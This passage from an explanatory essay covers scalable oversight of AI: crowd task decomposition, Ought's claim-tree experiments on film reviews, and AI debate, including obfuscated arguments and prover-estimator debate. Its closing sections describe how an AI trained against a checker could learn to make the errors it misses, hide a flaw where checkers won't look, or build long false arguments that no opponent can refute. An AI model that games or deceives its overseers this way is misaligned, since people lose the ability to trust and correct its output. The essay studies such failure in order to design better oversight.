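Finally, errors were easy to outvote because each move had one right answer, software could check whether two answers matched, and mistakes rarely recurred on the same move. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times.

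Even so, one move took 18 votes, and the model could have failed at it despite getting a million others right. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some responses read one list from the wrong end. They put disk 13 on disk 2 because they thought the top disk was number 14. Some of these responses wrote down the resulting position differently from others, so the software counted the same wrong move as two separate answers. This split the votes for the wrong move and made it easier for the correct move to win.

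*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes the success to combining tiny subtasks with a check on each one. Its theory doesn't cover debates between models, where messages can be persuasive and confidently worded but wrong.

Much of the work that developers want from AI agents has no known strategy. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined agents doing software engineering, computer tasks and science in runs of 20 to 200 steps. Most of the mistakes that started a failure were errors of reasoning and planning, which the Hanoi prompt had largely ruled out by supplying the plan.

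Errors also tend to cluster. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. A fixed error rate per step doesn't describe such runs well.

Meyerson and colleagues took a small step towards having models find the plan. They had models propose ways to split up multiplications, vote on the proposals, and then solve the parts. With enough voting, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of products of two six-digit numbers. But this was an easy case, because schoolbooks already contain methods for splitting up a multiplication.

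### Three jobs for three groups of workers

Software can count matching votes for a move in a puzzle, but two people who shorten a sentence well will probably write different sentences. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) introduced a way to check this kind of work. Its Microsoft Word add-in, also called Soylent, sent text to Mechanical Turk for shortening or proofreading.

As a rule of thumb, they found about 30% of workers' answers to open-ended tasks poor. Some workers did too little. One person who had to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes corrected a single letter. Others did too much, such as the person who replaced one adjective with a list of near-synonyms and made the sentence ungrammatical. Soylent therefore split the work into three stages, called Find-Fix-Verify:

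1. **Find.** About ten workers mark passages that need work. The software keeps those that at least 20% of them agree on.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers each rewrite one of these passages. They can see the whole paragraph but can't change the rest of it.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers vote for the best version or reject bad ones.

If the same person found and fixed errors, a lazy worker would choose the easiest one, and everyone might fix the same typo. Separating the jobs lets the software assign somebody to each passage and track which rewrites address the same problem, so voters can compare them. Workers can't vote on passages they rewrote.

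Bernstein and colleagues tested the shortening tool on five texts and cut them to between 78% and 90% of their original length. Of 126 suggested cuts, 37 made the text ungrammatical. The Verify step caught 19 of these but also rejected 15 grammatical suggestions, so it was wrong about 26% of the time. It reduced the share of ungrammatical suggestions from 29% to 20%, so it helped but was far from reliable.

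Workers proofreading texts with 49 errors found 33 and correctly fixed 29 of those, even though 45% of the suggested corrections were ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues took this as a sign that workers are much better at checking than at writing. Of the 20 errors that remained, 16 had been missed at the Find stage. The Verify stage could not catch these because its workers voted only on suggested fixes. The other four were in passages that also contained a more obvious error.

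Word's grammar checker found only 15 errors, but the workers had missed seven of those. Together, Word and the workers found 40 of the 49 errors. A weak checker can be valuable if it makes different mistakes from the workers, because voting doesn't correct mistakes that similar workers share. For example, several workers didn't know what a GUI (a graphical user interface) was, so they couldn't tell that the writer meant the plural.

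The average paragraph cost $1.41 to shorten and $3.40 to proofread. Shortening took about two minutes of work, plus more than 18 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the subtasks.

Separating the passages caused another problem. In one technical text, one worker cut a phrase and another cut its explanation in brackets, and neither could predict what the other would do. In a commentary on Soylent, Kittur (2015) pointed out that changes to large or related areas of a text can reduce its quality.

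### Solving mysteries in five steps

Soylent's workers could see the whole paragraph they were editing. In *CrowdIA*, Li, Luther and North (2018) tried a harder job, with evidence spread over several documents and each step dependent on the one before. They modelled their five steps on how intelligence analysts work, and later reused them in *Dropping the Baton?* Three or more workers voted on each choice, and a second worker reviewed each piece of writing.

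| Mystery | Documents | Workers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trampled Mr Potter's flowers? | 3 | 5 | Solved |
| Who killed Mr Boddy? | 9 | 76 | Solved |
| Where will terrorists set off a bomb? | 13 | 135 | Lost by one vote |

The second and third mysteries cost about $50 per run. In the murder case, one worker picked the wrong suspect because they doubted that a woman could overpower the victim, but the other voters chose the right one.

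The third mystery was an earlier version of the New York Stock Exchange plot in *Dropping the Baton?*. In the final round, workers preferred the New Jersey town where the terrorists had stored the bomb, by one vote. When extracting facts, earlier workers had left out that one of the terrorists worked at the stock exchange. Li and colleagues think this omission is why the crowd got the answer wrong. With a vote that close, other workers might have chosen correctly anyway, but they would have been missing the same fact.

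An unnecessary document did much less harm, because later workers could discard it, whereas they couldn't recover one they never received. The workers who chose the documents let through one irrelevant report, but those who sorted the facts found nothing in it connected to the attack, so it dropped out.

Some voters also made the same mistake. One message in the invented plot mentioned an office meeting on 30 April, and two of the three workers who read it gave the location as Tel Aviv, a city none of the documents mentioned. A real bombing had taken place in Tel Aviv on that date in 2003, the year the plot was set. The two workers had presumably never been in contact, but they knew the same history or had looked up the same news.

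### How errors passed down the line

A wrong answer at the end of a chain could come from the last worker or an earlier one. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues ran a harder version of the bomb mystery twice in *Dropping the Baton?*. Workers in one run received the previous step's output, while workers in the other received correct material from the answer sheet at every step. The final write-up contained all six key facts in the run with correct material and one in the run with the crowd's own material.

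Workers made five types of error, and each type appeared in all of the first four steps:

| Type of error | Example | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Too little context | A worker suspected that a vending company was only a cover but still rated it a likely target | Choosing a target |
| Misreading | A worker listed Sudan and Afghanistan, where a terrorist had trained, as a possible target | Sorting facts |
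| Ignoring known facts | A worker chose a basement that the explosives had left four days before the attack | Sorting facts |
| Misunderstanding the subtask | A worker rejected a report about how the attack was funded because it gave no location | Choosing documents |
| Low effort | A worker explained a rating with the word "goode" | Choosing documents |

More voters would probably have made up for the worker who wrote "goode", but not for a missing document.

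Errors then spread to later steps. The first workers had rejected three relevant reports, which were lost to every later step, and accepted two misleading ones, which helped produce three false targets. Workers who sorted badly written notes also gave more careless explanations than those who sorted correct notes. The final write-up joined true facts to irrelevant ones.

Some errors disappeared without anyone looking for them. Workers ignored facts with no link to the plot and ruled out places that nobody would have a reason to attack. But the crowd still chose the wrong target, an apartment in Queens where two of the terrorists lived, because the stock exchange was no longer among the choices.

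Li and colleagues conclude that a chain of small steps can work if each step is good enough. The run with correct material supports this, but only because someone who knew the answer had removed every error between steps, which a supervisor who needs the crowd couldn't do.

### Sending conclusions back

Both mystery studies recommend sending work back to earlier steps. Someone reviews the conclusion, finds the step that went wrong, and tells new workers where the problem is and what to do about it. If their output changes, the later steps run again.

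The argument for returning to earlier steps is that people near the end know things the first workers couldn't. Someone choosing between targets may notice that two names belong to the same man and ask for the reports that earlier workers rejected because they didn't recognise his alias. In a preliminary study for CrowdIA, individuals worked through the steps alone, and everyone who tried the difficult mystery had to go back and improve earlier work. Most of them added documents and facts.

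*Dropping the Baton?* suggests that crowd workers could send back poor material themselves, since some of their explanations correctly identified what was missing. The software would limit how often they could do this, so that a job wasn't sent back endlessly.

Neither study tested any of this with a crowd. Going back to the reports could also make a wrong conclusion seem better supported. If workers reread them for evidence about the apartment in Queens, they would probably find more, because two terrorists did live there. It might be better to ask workers to look for evidence that the apartment was not the target, or for targets nobody had considered.

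Someone also has to suspect that the conclusion is wrong. Li and colleagues could compare the crowd's answer with an answer sheet, but the officer checking the bridge report has none, and so has no reason to send anyone to page 95.

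## Judging an argument one step at a time

The officer with the bridge report could ask the AI system to write its argument for reopening the bridge, supporting each point with a quotation from the report. Strangers could then check the argument one step at a time. Ought tried this kind of checking on film reviews, which are short enough for someone to read in full and check whether the strangers were right.

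### A game that was hard to finish

Ought's first attempt, in 2019, was a game about music reviews. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it gave rival answers. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave rival answers to those too, so each question went to another judge, who could ask more questions. Nobody could lie about what the text said, so a quotation could end a dispute.

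These games grew very large. In an extreme case that Ought reported, 22 people worked through 42 questions in one game over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Players also struggled to think of good questions, and many of their tactics suited only this game. One proposal was to avoid open-ended questioning by having the experts write out a complete argument for each answer at the start, which judges would then check. Ought's next experiment worked much like this.

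### Claim trees

Ought published the experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues. An expert, who was an Ought employee, read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built a claim tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting subclaims below it, and quotations from the review under each subclaim. If the claim was false, the expert had to make it look well supported. A second expert added rebuttals, which were quotations meant to undermine each step.

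One review discussed a film that China had banned. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes the politically charged reception it got.
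- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The main claim was false. The reviewer was glad that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics.

Each judge saw one step of a tree, without the review or the other steps. Some judges read a single subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others read the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. The tree about the banned film had five steps, one for each of its four subclaims and one for the main claim. The average tree had 4.2 steps.

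Ought called these depth-2 trees and made two simpler versions of each. At depth 1, the quotations supported the main claim directly, in one step. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim, which showed whether they could guess the answer without evidence.

### From estimates to a verdict

At least four people judged each step. Ought turned their estimates into a verdict as follows:

1. **Percentile.** For each step, take a chosen percentile of the estimates. The 50th is the median, and a lower percentile gives more influence to the judges with the most doubts.
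2. **Threshold.** Accept the step if the result is above a chosen threshold.
3. **Weakest link.** Accept the main claim only if every step passes.

With invented estimates, the tree about the banned film might look like this:

| Step | Judges' estimates (%) | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| First subclaim | 70, 80, 85, 90 | 77.5 |
| Second subclaim | 60, 80, 90, 95 | 75 |
| Third subclaim | 72, 80, 85, 95 | 78 |
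| Fourth subclaim | 80, 90, 90, 100 | 87.5 |
| Main claim, given the subclaims | 25, 65, 70, 90 | 55 |

The 25th percentile of four estimates lies three quarters of the way from the lowest to the second lowest. For the last step, that is 55. If the threshold is 50, all five steps pass and the procedure mistakenly accepts the claim. Ought's real judges made the same mistake at this setting.

The weakest-link rule makes sense because an argument that needs all its steps fails if one of them is wrong. An average could hide the bad step. For example, four steps scored at 90% and one at 10% average 74%. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining evaluation scores, recommends the weakest-link rule as the default where safety is at stake. It cites evidence that the least confident step in a model's reasoning predicts failure better than any average does.

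The weakest-link rule can still overrate long arguments. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) compares it with multiplying the strengths of the steps. If an argument has five independent steps, each 80% likely to hold, the weakest-link rule rates it at 80%, but the chance that all five hold is 33%.

Ought prioritized precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, over recall, the share of true claims that the procedure accepts. This is a reasonable priority for overseeing AI. An officer who wrongly rejects a sound argument can ask for a better one, whereas accepting a false argument may lead them to send lorries over a damaged bridge.

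### What the judges got right

The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgements. Without evidence, the judges did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 right.

For each depth, Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%:

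| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the procedure accepted 10 true claims and 1 false one, and rejected 14 true claims and 24 false ones. It was therefore right about 34 of the 49 claims, while rejecting every claim would have been right about 25.

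The precision of 0.91 also depends on the mix of claims, about half of which were true. Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 claims and 900 are false. At the same acceptance rates, the procedure would accept about 42 of the 100 true claims and 36 of the 900 false ones, so precision would fall to 0.54.

Splitting the argument further did not clearly help. Judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim at depth 2 than at depth 1, which Ought doesn't treat as a real difference. The judges of main claims at depth 2 even had an advantage, because they could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of quotations. Both groups also saw up to 200 characters of rebuttals. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people can judge a claim from selected quotations, but hardly any that a tree of steps works better than a single step.

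### Settings chosen afterwards

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the results, using the same trees on which it measured performance. This can be misleading. For example, the judges in the depth-0 column saw no evidence, yet one setting had perfect precision because it happened to let through two true claims and no false ones.

Other settings gave much worse results at depth 2:

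| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The second row is the kind of setting someone might have picked in advance. It implies that the procedure accepted 12 of the 24 true claims and 8 of the 25 false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the invented example, the result changes with the settings even though the judges' opinions stay the same. The procedure accepts the claim with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, but rejects it with the median and a threshold of 75. With the 1st percentile, it accepts the claim at a threshold of 23 and rejects it at 29.

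The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the expert knew that the claim was false. The doubters were therefore more informative than the average judge, so the 1st percentile worked best. But at that percentile the verdict depends almost entirely on the lowest estimate, and a step with more judges is more likely to get a very low one. Ought did not give every step the same number of judges, so some trees may have failed partly because more people judged their steps.

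The data still contain some signal. When each step is scored by the 25th percentile of its judges' estimates, nine of the 25 false trees have a step below 25%, compared with only one of the true trees. So when about a quarter of a step's judges gave it such a low estimate, the main claim was usually false. But the other 16 false trees had no step that scored this low.

Ought suspected that the task was not clear enough to its judges. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a similar problem among people who label whether a set of statements supports a conclusion, and finds that a definition with several separate parts led to cleaner labels. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gives detailed rules to an AI judge that compares a medical claim with a single quotation. The judge must ignore outside knowledge, give less credit when it can't decide, and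 say whether the claim overstates the quotation or adds something to it. Similar rules might have helped Ought's judges agree more often.

Rules can't remove all the disagreement. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, current oversight schemes assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask. But experts will disagree on some subtasks in alignment research, such as judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

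### When the rest of the review cancels a quotation

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations from a review, in which the reviewer calls the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and says the film turns into one "about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations may well picture teenagers. Someone who reads the whole review can tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, partly because one of the activists has graduated from college.

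In cases like this, the claim is more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. The judge can therefore answer the question correctly and the procedure still reaches the wrong verdict. Rebuttals were supposed to prevent this context loss, but each could quote only about 200 characters from a review of perhaps 5,000. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases the clues were scattered through the review, and no short extract would have shown what the critic meant.

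Ought proposed letting rebuttals make claims of their own. The second expert could then write "These activists are adults" and support it with quotations for another judge to check. This should work whenever someone who has read the whole text can say what is wrong. It would also help with the bridge report, where a rebutter who had read page 95 could quote the sentence about the barge. If a text is too long for any person to read, though, the rebutter would have to be another AI system.

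The same problem affects automated fact-checking, where programs often split a text into small claims and check each one. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents summaries of TV episodes and books in which every claim is correct but the story as a whole is false. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no rule guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

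*The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes that software compare each piece of evidence with the full claim as well as the part it is meant to support. Ought could have done something similar by showing the main claim to the people who judged subclaims. They would have had one more sentence to read, but seeing the main claim might have made them more willing to accept a subclaim that fitted it.

### Noticing what is missing

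Ought examined the errors at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50. It listed nine false claims that the procedure accepted, one more than the precision figure implies. In eight of these cases, judges overlooked that part of a claim had no evidence.

In the tree about the banned film, for example, the judges of the main claim had all the information they needed to find the gap. They could see all four subclaims, and none stated that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. But the subclaims mention politics repeatedly and end with the reviewer's excitement, so it is easy to connect the two. The rebutter could not point out the gap, because no quotation from the review would have shown that something was missing from the argument.

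Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found that the way an AI judge splits the material affects whether it detects gaps. The judges compared answers with reference answers, and some of the answers contained only half of what they should. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 identified 16% of these incomplete answers when it listed the claims in the answer and checked each one, but 87% when it listed the claims in the reference and looked for each in the answer.

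The second method suited this test almost perfectly, because Zhang had made the incomplete answers by leaving out half of the reference. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by a looser standard, checking the claims in the answer did slightly better than judging the answer as a whole. Still, the large gap arose because a judge who goes through what an answer contains has no list of what it leaves out.

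The same idea could help with claim trees. Instead of asking whether the subclaims support the main claim, one could split the main claim into its requirements:

- Was the reviewer glad that the film had spread?
- Did it spread around the world despite a ban in China?
- Was the reviewer glad about its political statement in particular?

A judge who looks for evidence of the third point will find none. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a system that checks answers from web searches in this way. People who checked a sample of its judgements agreed with about 96% of them. Its questions were factual, however, and it is probably harder to list everything that must be true to say that a reviewer was glad. The software also has to split the claim properly. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a model did not split a claim with several parts, it tended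 to accept the whole claim on evidence for only some of them.

### What a larger tree could fix

The procedure also rejected 12 true claims at this setting. Ought traced the errors of both kinds to several causes, and one tree could have more than one:

| Cause | False claims accepted (9) | True claims rejected (12) | Would a larger tree help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 | – | Only if a rebuttal could name the gap |
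| A step was too complex | 8 | – | Yes, if an expert could split it |
| A quotation was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | – | Yes, if rebuttals could be claims |
| The evidence was indirect or ambiguous | – | 6 | Perhaps |
| The main claim was not clearly true or false | 3 | 5 | No |
| The expert made mistakes in building the tree | – | 8 | No |
| The rebuttals were badly chosen | 2 | – | No |

Unclear claims and careless experts are quality control problems. Ought suggested having several people review a claim before anyone builds a tree for it. A supervisor can't always screen out unclear claims this way, because some important questions don't have clear answers.

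Indirect evidence is harder to deal with. One film review describes the troubles of a woman named Ruth, who looks after a racist old man, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has a stranger spoil the end of her novel. The reviewer doesn't say in any one sentence that the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole makes it sound good. An expert who has to prove this with a few short quotations will struggle.

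Ought expected larger trees to help, since they would have room for more of these hints. But under the weakest-link rule, every additional step is another chance to reject a true claim. If judges accept a sound step 80% of the time, they would accept a tree with four sound steps 41% of the time, which is close to the recall that Ought observed. They would accept a tree with 20 sound steps about 1% of the time. For larger trees to work, judges would have to be much more reliable on each step, which might be possible if each step were simpler.

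A conclusion supported by weak hints also doesn't need every hint to be true. If nine of ten hints are sound, the conclusion may be safe, but a tree that lists all ten as subclaims fails because of the tenth. The rule suits a proof, in which each line depends on earlier ones, better than a general impression that builds up over a page. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Ought's for philosophical questions and argues that people find an argument easier to evaluate alongside other arguments and theories on the subject.

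### After 2020

Ought planned to move on to trees of depth 5 and to claims about whole collections of books, but its later posts were about forecasting and then Elicit, an AI research assistant. In a 2022 Q&A, Ought said that its findings had seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task. When an experiment failed, Ought's staff could not easily tell whether they had picked an unsuitable task or the method didn't work.

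Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment, with either people or models as the judges. The nearest studies with people tested debate, in which judges see both sides of an argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counter-arguments. People did about as well without any arguments. Those judges saw whole arguments, so the result doesn't show whether judging single steps would have worked better or worse.

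Ought also never compared its judges with people who could simply question an expert about the review. That baseline is hard for any oversight method to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that there is no known public test in which human judges using such a method did better than judges who freely consulted a modern frontier model.

The closest test with models is in mathematics. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had a model list the earlier steps that each step of a solution depends on. The model then checked each step's logic against only those premises, and its arithmetic with no context. For comparison, the same model classified each step when given the whole solution up to that point.

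GPT-4o correctly classified 70% of the steps in wrong solutions to competition problems when it was given only the premises, compared with 51% when it was given the full context. Mukherjee and colleagues think that irrelevant context distracts models and that models tend to call steps correct. Some of the improvement, though, came from software that, once the model had found a mistake, followed the links between steps and marked the later ones that depended on it.

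In correct solutions, GPT-4o classified 99% of steps correctly with full context and 92% with premises alone. This difference grows under the weakest-link rule, which fails a solution if any step is judged wrong. If the false alarms were independent, a correct ten-step solution would pass 87% of the time with full context and 43% with premises alone.

Mathematics also suits this method unusually well. Mukherjee and colleagues define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps from which someone can verify it, so a step and its premises form a self-contained subtask. The models they tested were good at finding these premises, and the best found over 90% of them on easier problems. The premises of the line about slumming brats, by contrast, include most of the review.

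## Arguments whose flaw no checker can find

Crowd workers were careless and sometimes lazy, but hardly any wanted the requester to get a wrong answer. An AI system might want that, or might behave as though it did because training rewarded it for passing checks. Suppose a checker catches nine of the ten common kinds of error. Careless people make all ten kinds, so the checker catches most of their mistakes. A system trained against the same checker for thousands of rounds will mostly make the tenth kind, which the checker misses.

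Such a system also writes the argument, so it can divide the conclusion so that the weak point falls where checkers are least likely to notice it. *Confirmation bias* cites research in which judges heard from a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the right or the wrong answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and this made the judges' answers less accurate.

The experts who built Ought's false claim trees were also trying to fool the judges. But the film reviews were short, so a second expert could read a whole review and see why the claim was false. A false argument is much harder to deal with when the checker knows it is wrong but can't find the mistake.

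### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two AI models. Both receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Because only one model can win, each can improve its chances by exposing the other's mistakes.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge can't compare every destination, but can find out how long the express service takes. A debater who switches to a new argument loses, so the debate follows one line of disagreement until it reaches something the judge can check.

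Ought's judges had to approve every step of a tree, while a debate judge only has to settle the disputed step, which the opponent has chosen because it looks wrong. The debate judge also sees the statements that led to the disputed step, which reduces context loss.

Irving and colleagues show how much work this could save with a debate about prime numbers. Suppose Alice gives a wrong total for the number of primes below a million. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of those counts must also be wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice divides it again, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left. By then the judge has done some addition and only has to check whether that number is prime.

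In theory, judges can settle a debate by inspecting even less of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that a judge needs to inspect at most about 23 bits of a debate about a computation with a million logic gates.

But Bob can choose the right half only if he can count the primes himself. The 2018 theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, which real models don't have. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that only experiments could show when this is true. In their own experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a third program, which had to identify the digit. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But both debating programs could see the whole digit, so the honest one always had the information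 it needed.

### Debates about physics

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tried debate with people in all the roles. The questions were physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Judges hired online were often inattentive, so the researchers screened them. To qualify, a judge had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

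Dishonest debaters used many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. For example, they made debaters commit to a definite set of claims to stop them from avoiding awkward questions. The one trick that still worked after every change was to build a long argument for a false answer in which neither side could find the mistake. Dishonest debaters could apparently do this for all the physics questions in the study. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

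A simple version uses only logic. Suppose F is false and a debater wants to prove it. The debater chooses a statement A that neither side can settle, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these prove F, so one of them must be false, but only someone who can settle A knows which one. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, using another unsettled statement, to get four claims with exactly one false. Seven rounds in all produce 128 claims, only one of which is false.

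The opponent may be certain that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to help the judge. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number is not prime, but there is no publicly known quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factors below some point and also claim that it has none above it. To say which claim is false, the opponent would have to learn where the factors are. Judges could probably learn to distrust this argument, but Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

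### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an AI system presents an argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold. One step is false, so the argument doesn't support its conclusion, but neither the system nor its opponent knows which step it is. The opponent can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. If the opponent disputes a step at random, the judge will find it sound 99 times out of 100 and side with the system.

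Judging every step separately doesn't solve this. A judge can reasonably be 99% confident in each step of a flawed 100-step argument. The weakest-link rule would then score the whole argument at 99%, while multiplying the steps as if they were independent would give 37%. An honest argument with 100 true steps would get the same scores from a judge who is never more than 99% sure of anything.

Spot checks can separate the two, but only slowly. If half of all such arguments are sound and the other half contain one false step, the numbers are:

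| Steps checked, all found sound | Chance that a false argument gets this far | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% |

The judge has to check nearly everything, which is the work that debate was supposed to avoid.

A supervisor who rejected every long argument of this kind would also reject many true conclusions that need one. An experienced physicist may see an answer quickly, using concepts that took years to learn. To convince a layperson, the physicist has to replace those concepts with many small steps, and a mistake in any of them could ruin the argument. Two of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano published had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out.

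A dishonest opponent can defeat every long true argument if saying "there is probably a mistake here somewhere" is enough to win, but a dishonest author can get long false arguments accepted if that reply always loses. The judge could side with the author given good reason to think the opponent would have found any mistake. But often the author's only reason is an intuition from solving many similar problems, which the judge can't check.

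Iterated amplification has the same weakness, because a model can split a question into subquestions that its copies can't answer reliably. It is less clear how often such arguments arise outside these debates. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically shown the arguments from their debates to other experts, some of whom might have found the mistakes.

### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply is a different set of rules, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how doubtful each part of the argument is. The author, called the prover, has to show that those doubts are wrong. In simplified form:

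1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely the answer is to be right.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim, until they reach something a person can judge.

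The prover gains more for exposing a larger error, and the estimator loses the same amount. An error counts if the estimator's probabilities contradict each other from one round to the next, or if the last one differs from the human judgement. Later rounds are worth more, so an estimator can't gain by misreporting its probabilities early and reporting them honestly at the end.

The estimator can respond to the 100-step argument by saying that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every step a 99% probability of being true and the whole argument a probability of zero. The prover then has to find a step where 99% is badly wrong. But the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, and will almost certainly pick a true step, where the estimate is off by one percentage point. The prover gains almost nothing from that, so the estimator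 wins without finding the flaw.

Now suppose all 100 steps are true, and a dishonest estimator says the same thing. The estimator is wrong by 100 points about the argument but by only one point about each step, so an honest prover also earns next to nothing. To avoid this, the argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't greatly change the probability of its conclusion:

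```
change in the conclusion ≤ ρ × largest change in any subclaim
```

An argument with a low ρ (rho) is stable. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, because one-point changes in the steps can add up to a 100-point change in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 200 of 300 studies do, 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority. That is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4.

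Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator if the prover can answer every subclaim. They also proved that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without vastly more computing power, even if the argument is unstable. Unstable arguments therefore make the method less useful but not less safe, because it rejects them whether they are true or false. The original proof relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined the project corrected in a version dated July 2026.

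A result that holds on average still allows mistakes on individual questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed this limitation with simpler rules. The author says which subclaims are true, and the opponent wins immediately by showing that the argument is too unstable. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the author must defend it in the same way. If the conclusion is wrong, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of leading to another false statement. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, one debate catches the author at least 1 time in 64, and 300 debates would catch the author more than 99% of the time.

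Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no set of rules can do much better for the same breakdown of an argument if it can only ask human judges questions. When 100 steps must all hold, there is no way to avoid checking most of them.

### Which arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability in empirical science and law, where a conclusion often rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The film review about Ruth's troubles is a good example, because a reader can't tell from any single hint whether the film sounds good.

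The crowds failed mostly on tasks where one detail mattered a great deal. In Ought's longest relay, a single wrong line spoiled a program that 41 people had worked on. In the bomb mystery, the answer depended on a few reports, and workers threw out the one about the stock exchange. For tasks like these, it seems unrealistic to expect the first argument that comes to mind to be stable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope to handle precise arguments separately, by having software check formal proofs of them. That could help with the relay's program, but nobody can write a formal proof that a barge did no damage. This matters because plans for overseeing AI already rely on stability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, for example, outlines how a developer might argue that a model is safe. It relies on the stability condition to rule out obfuscated arguments.

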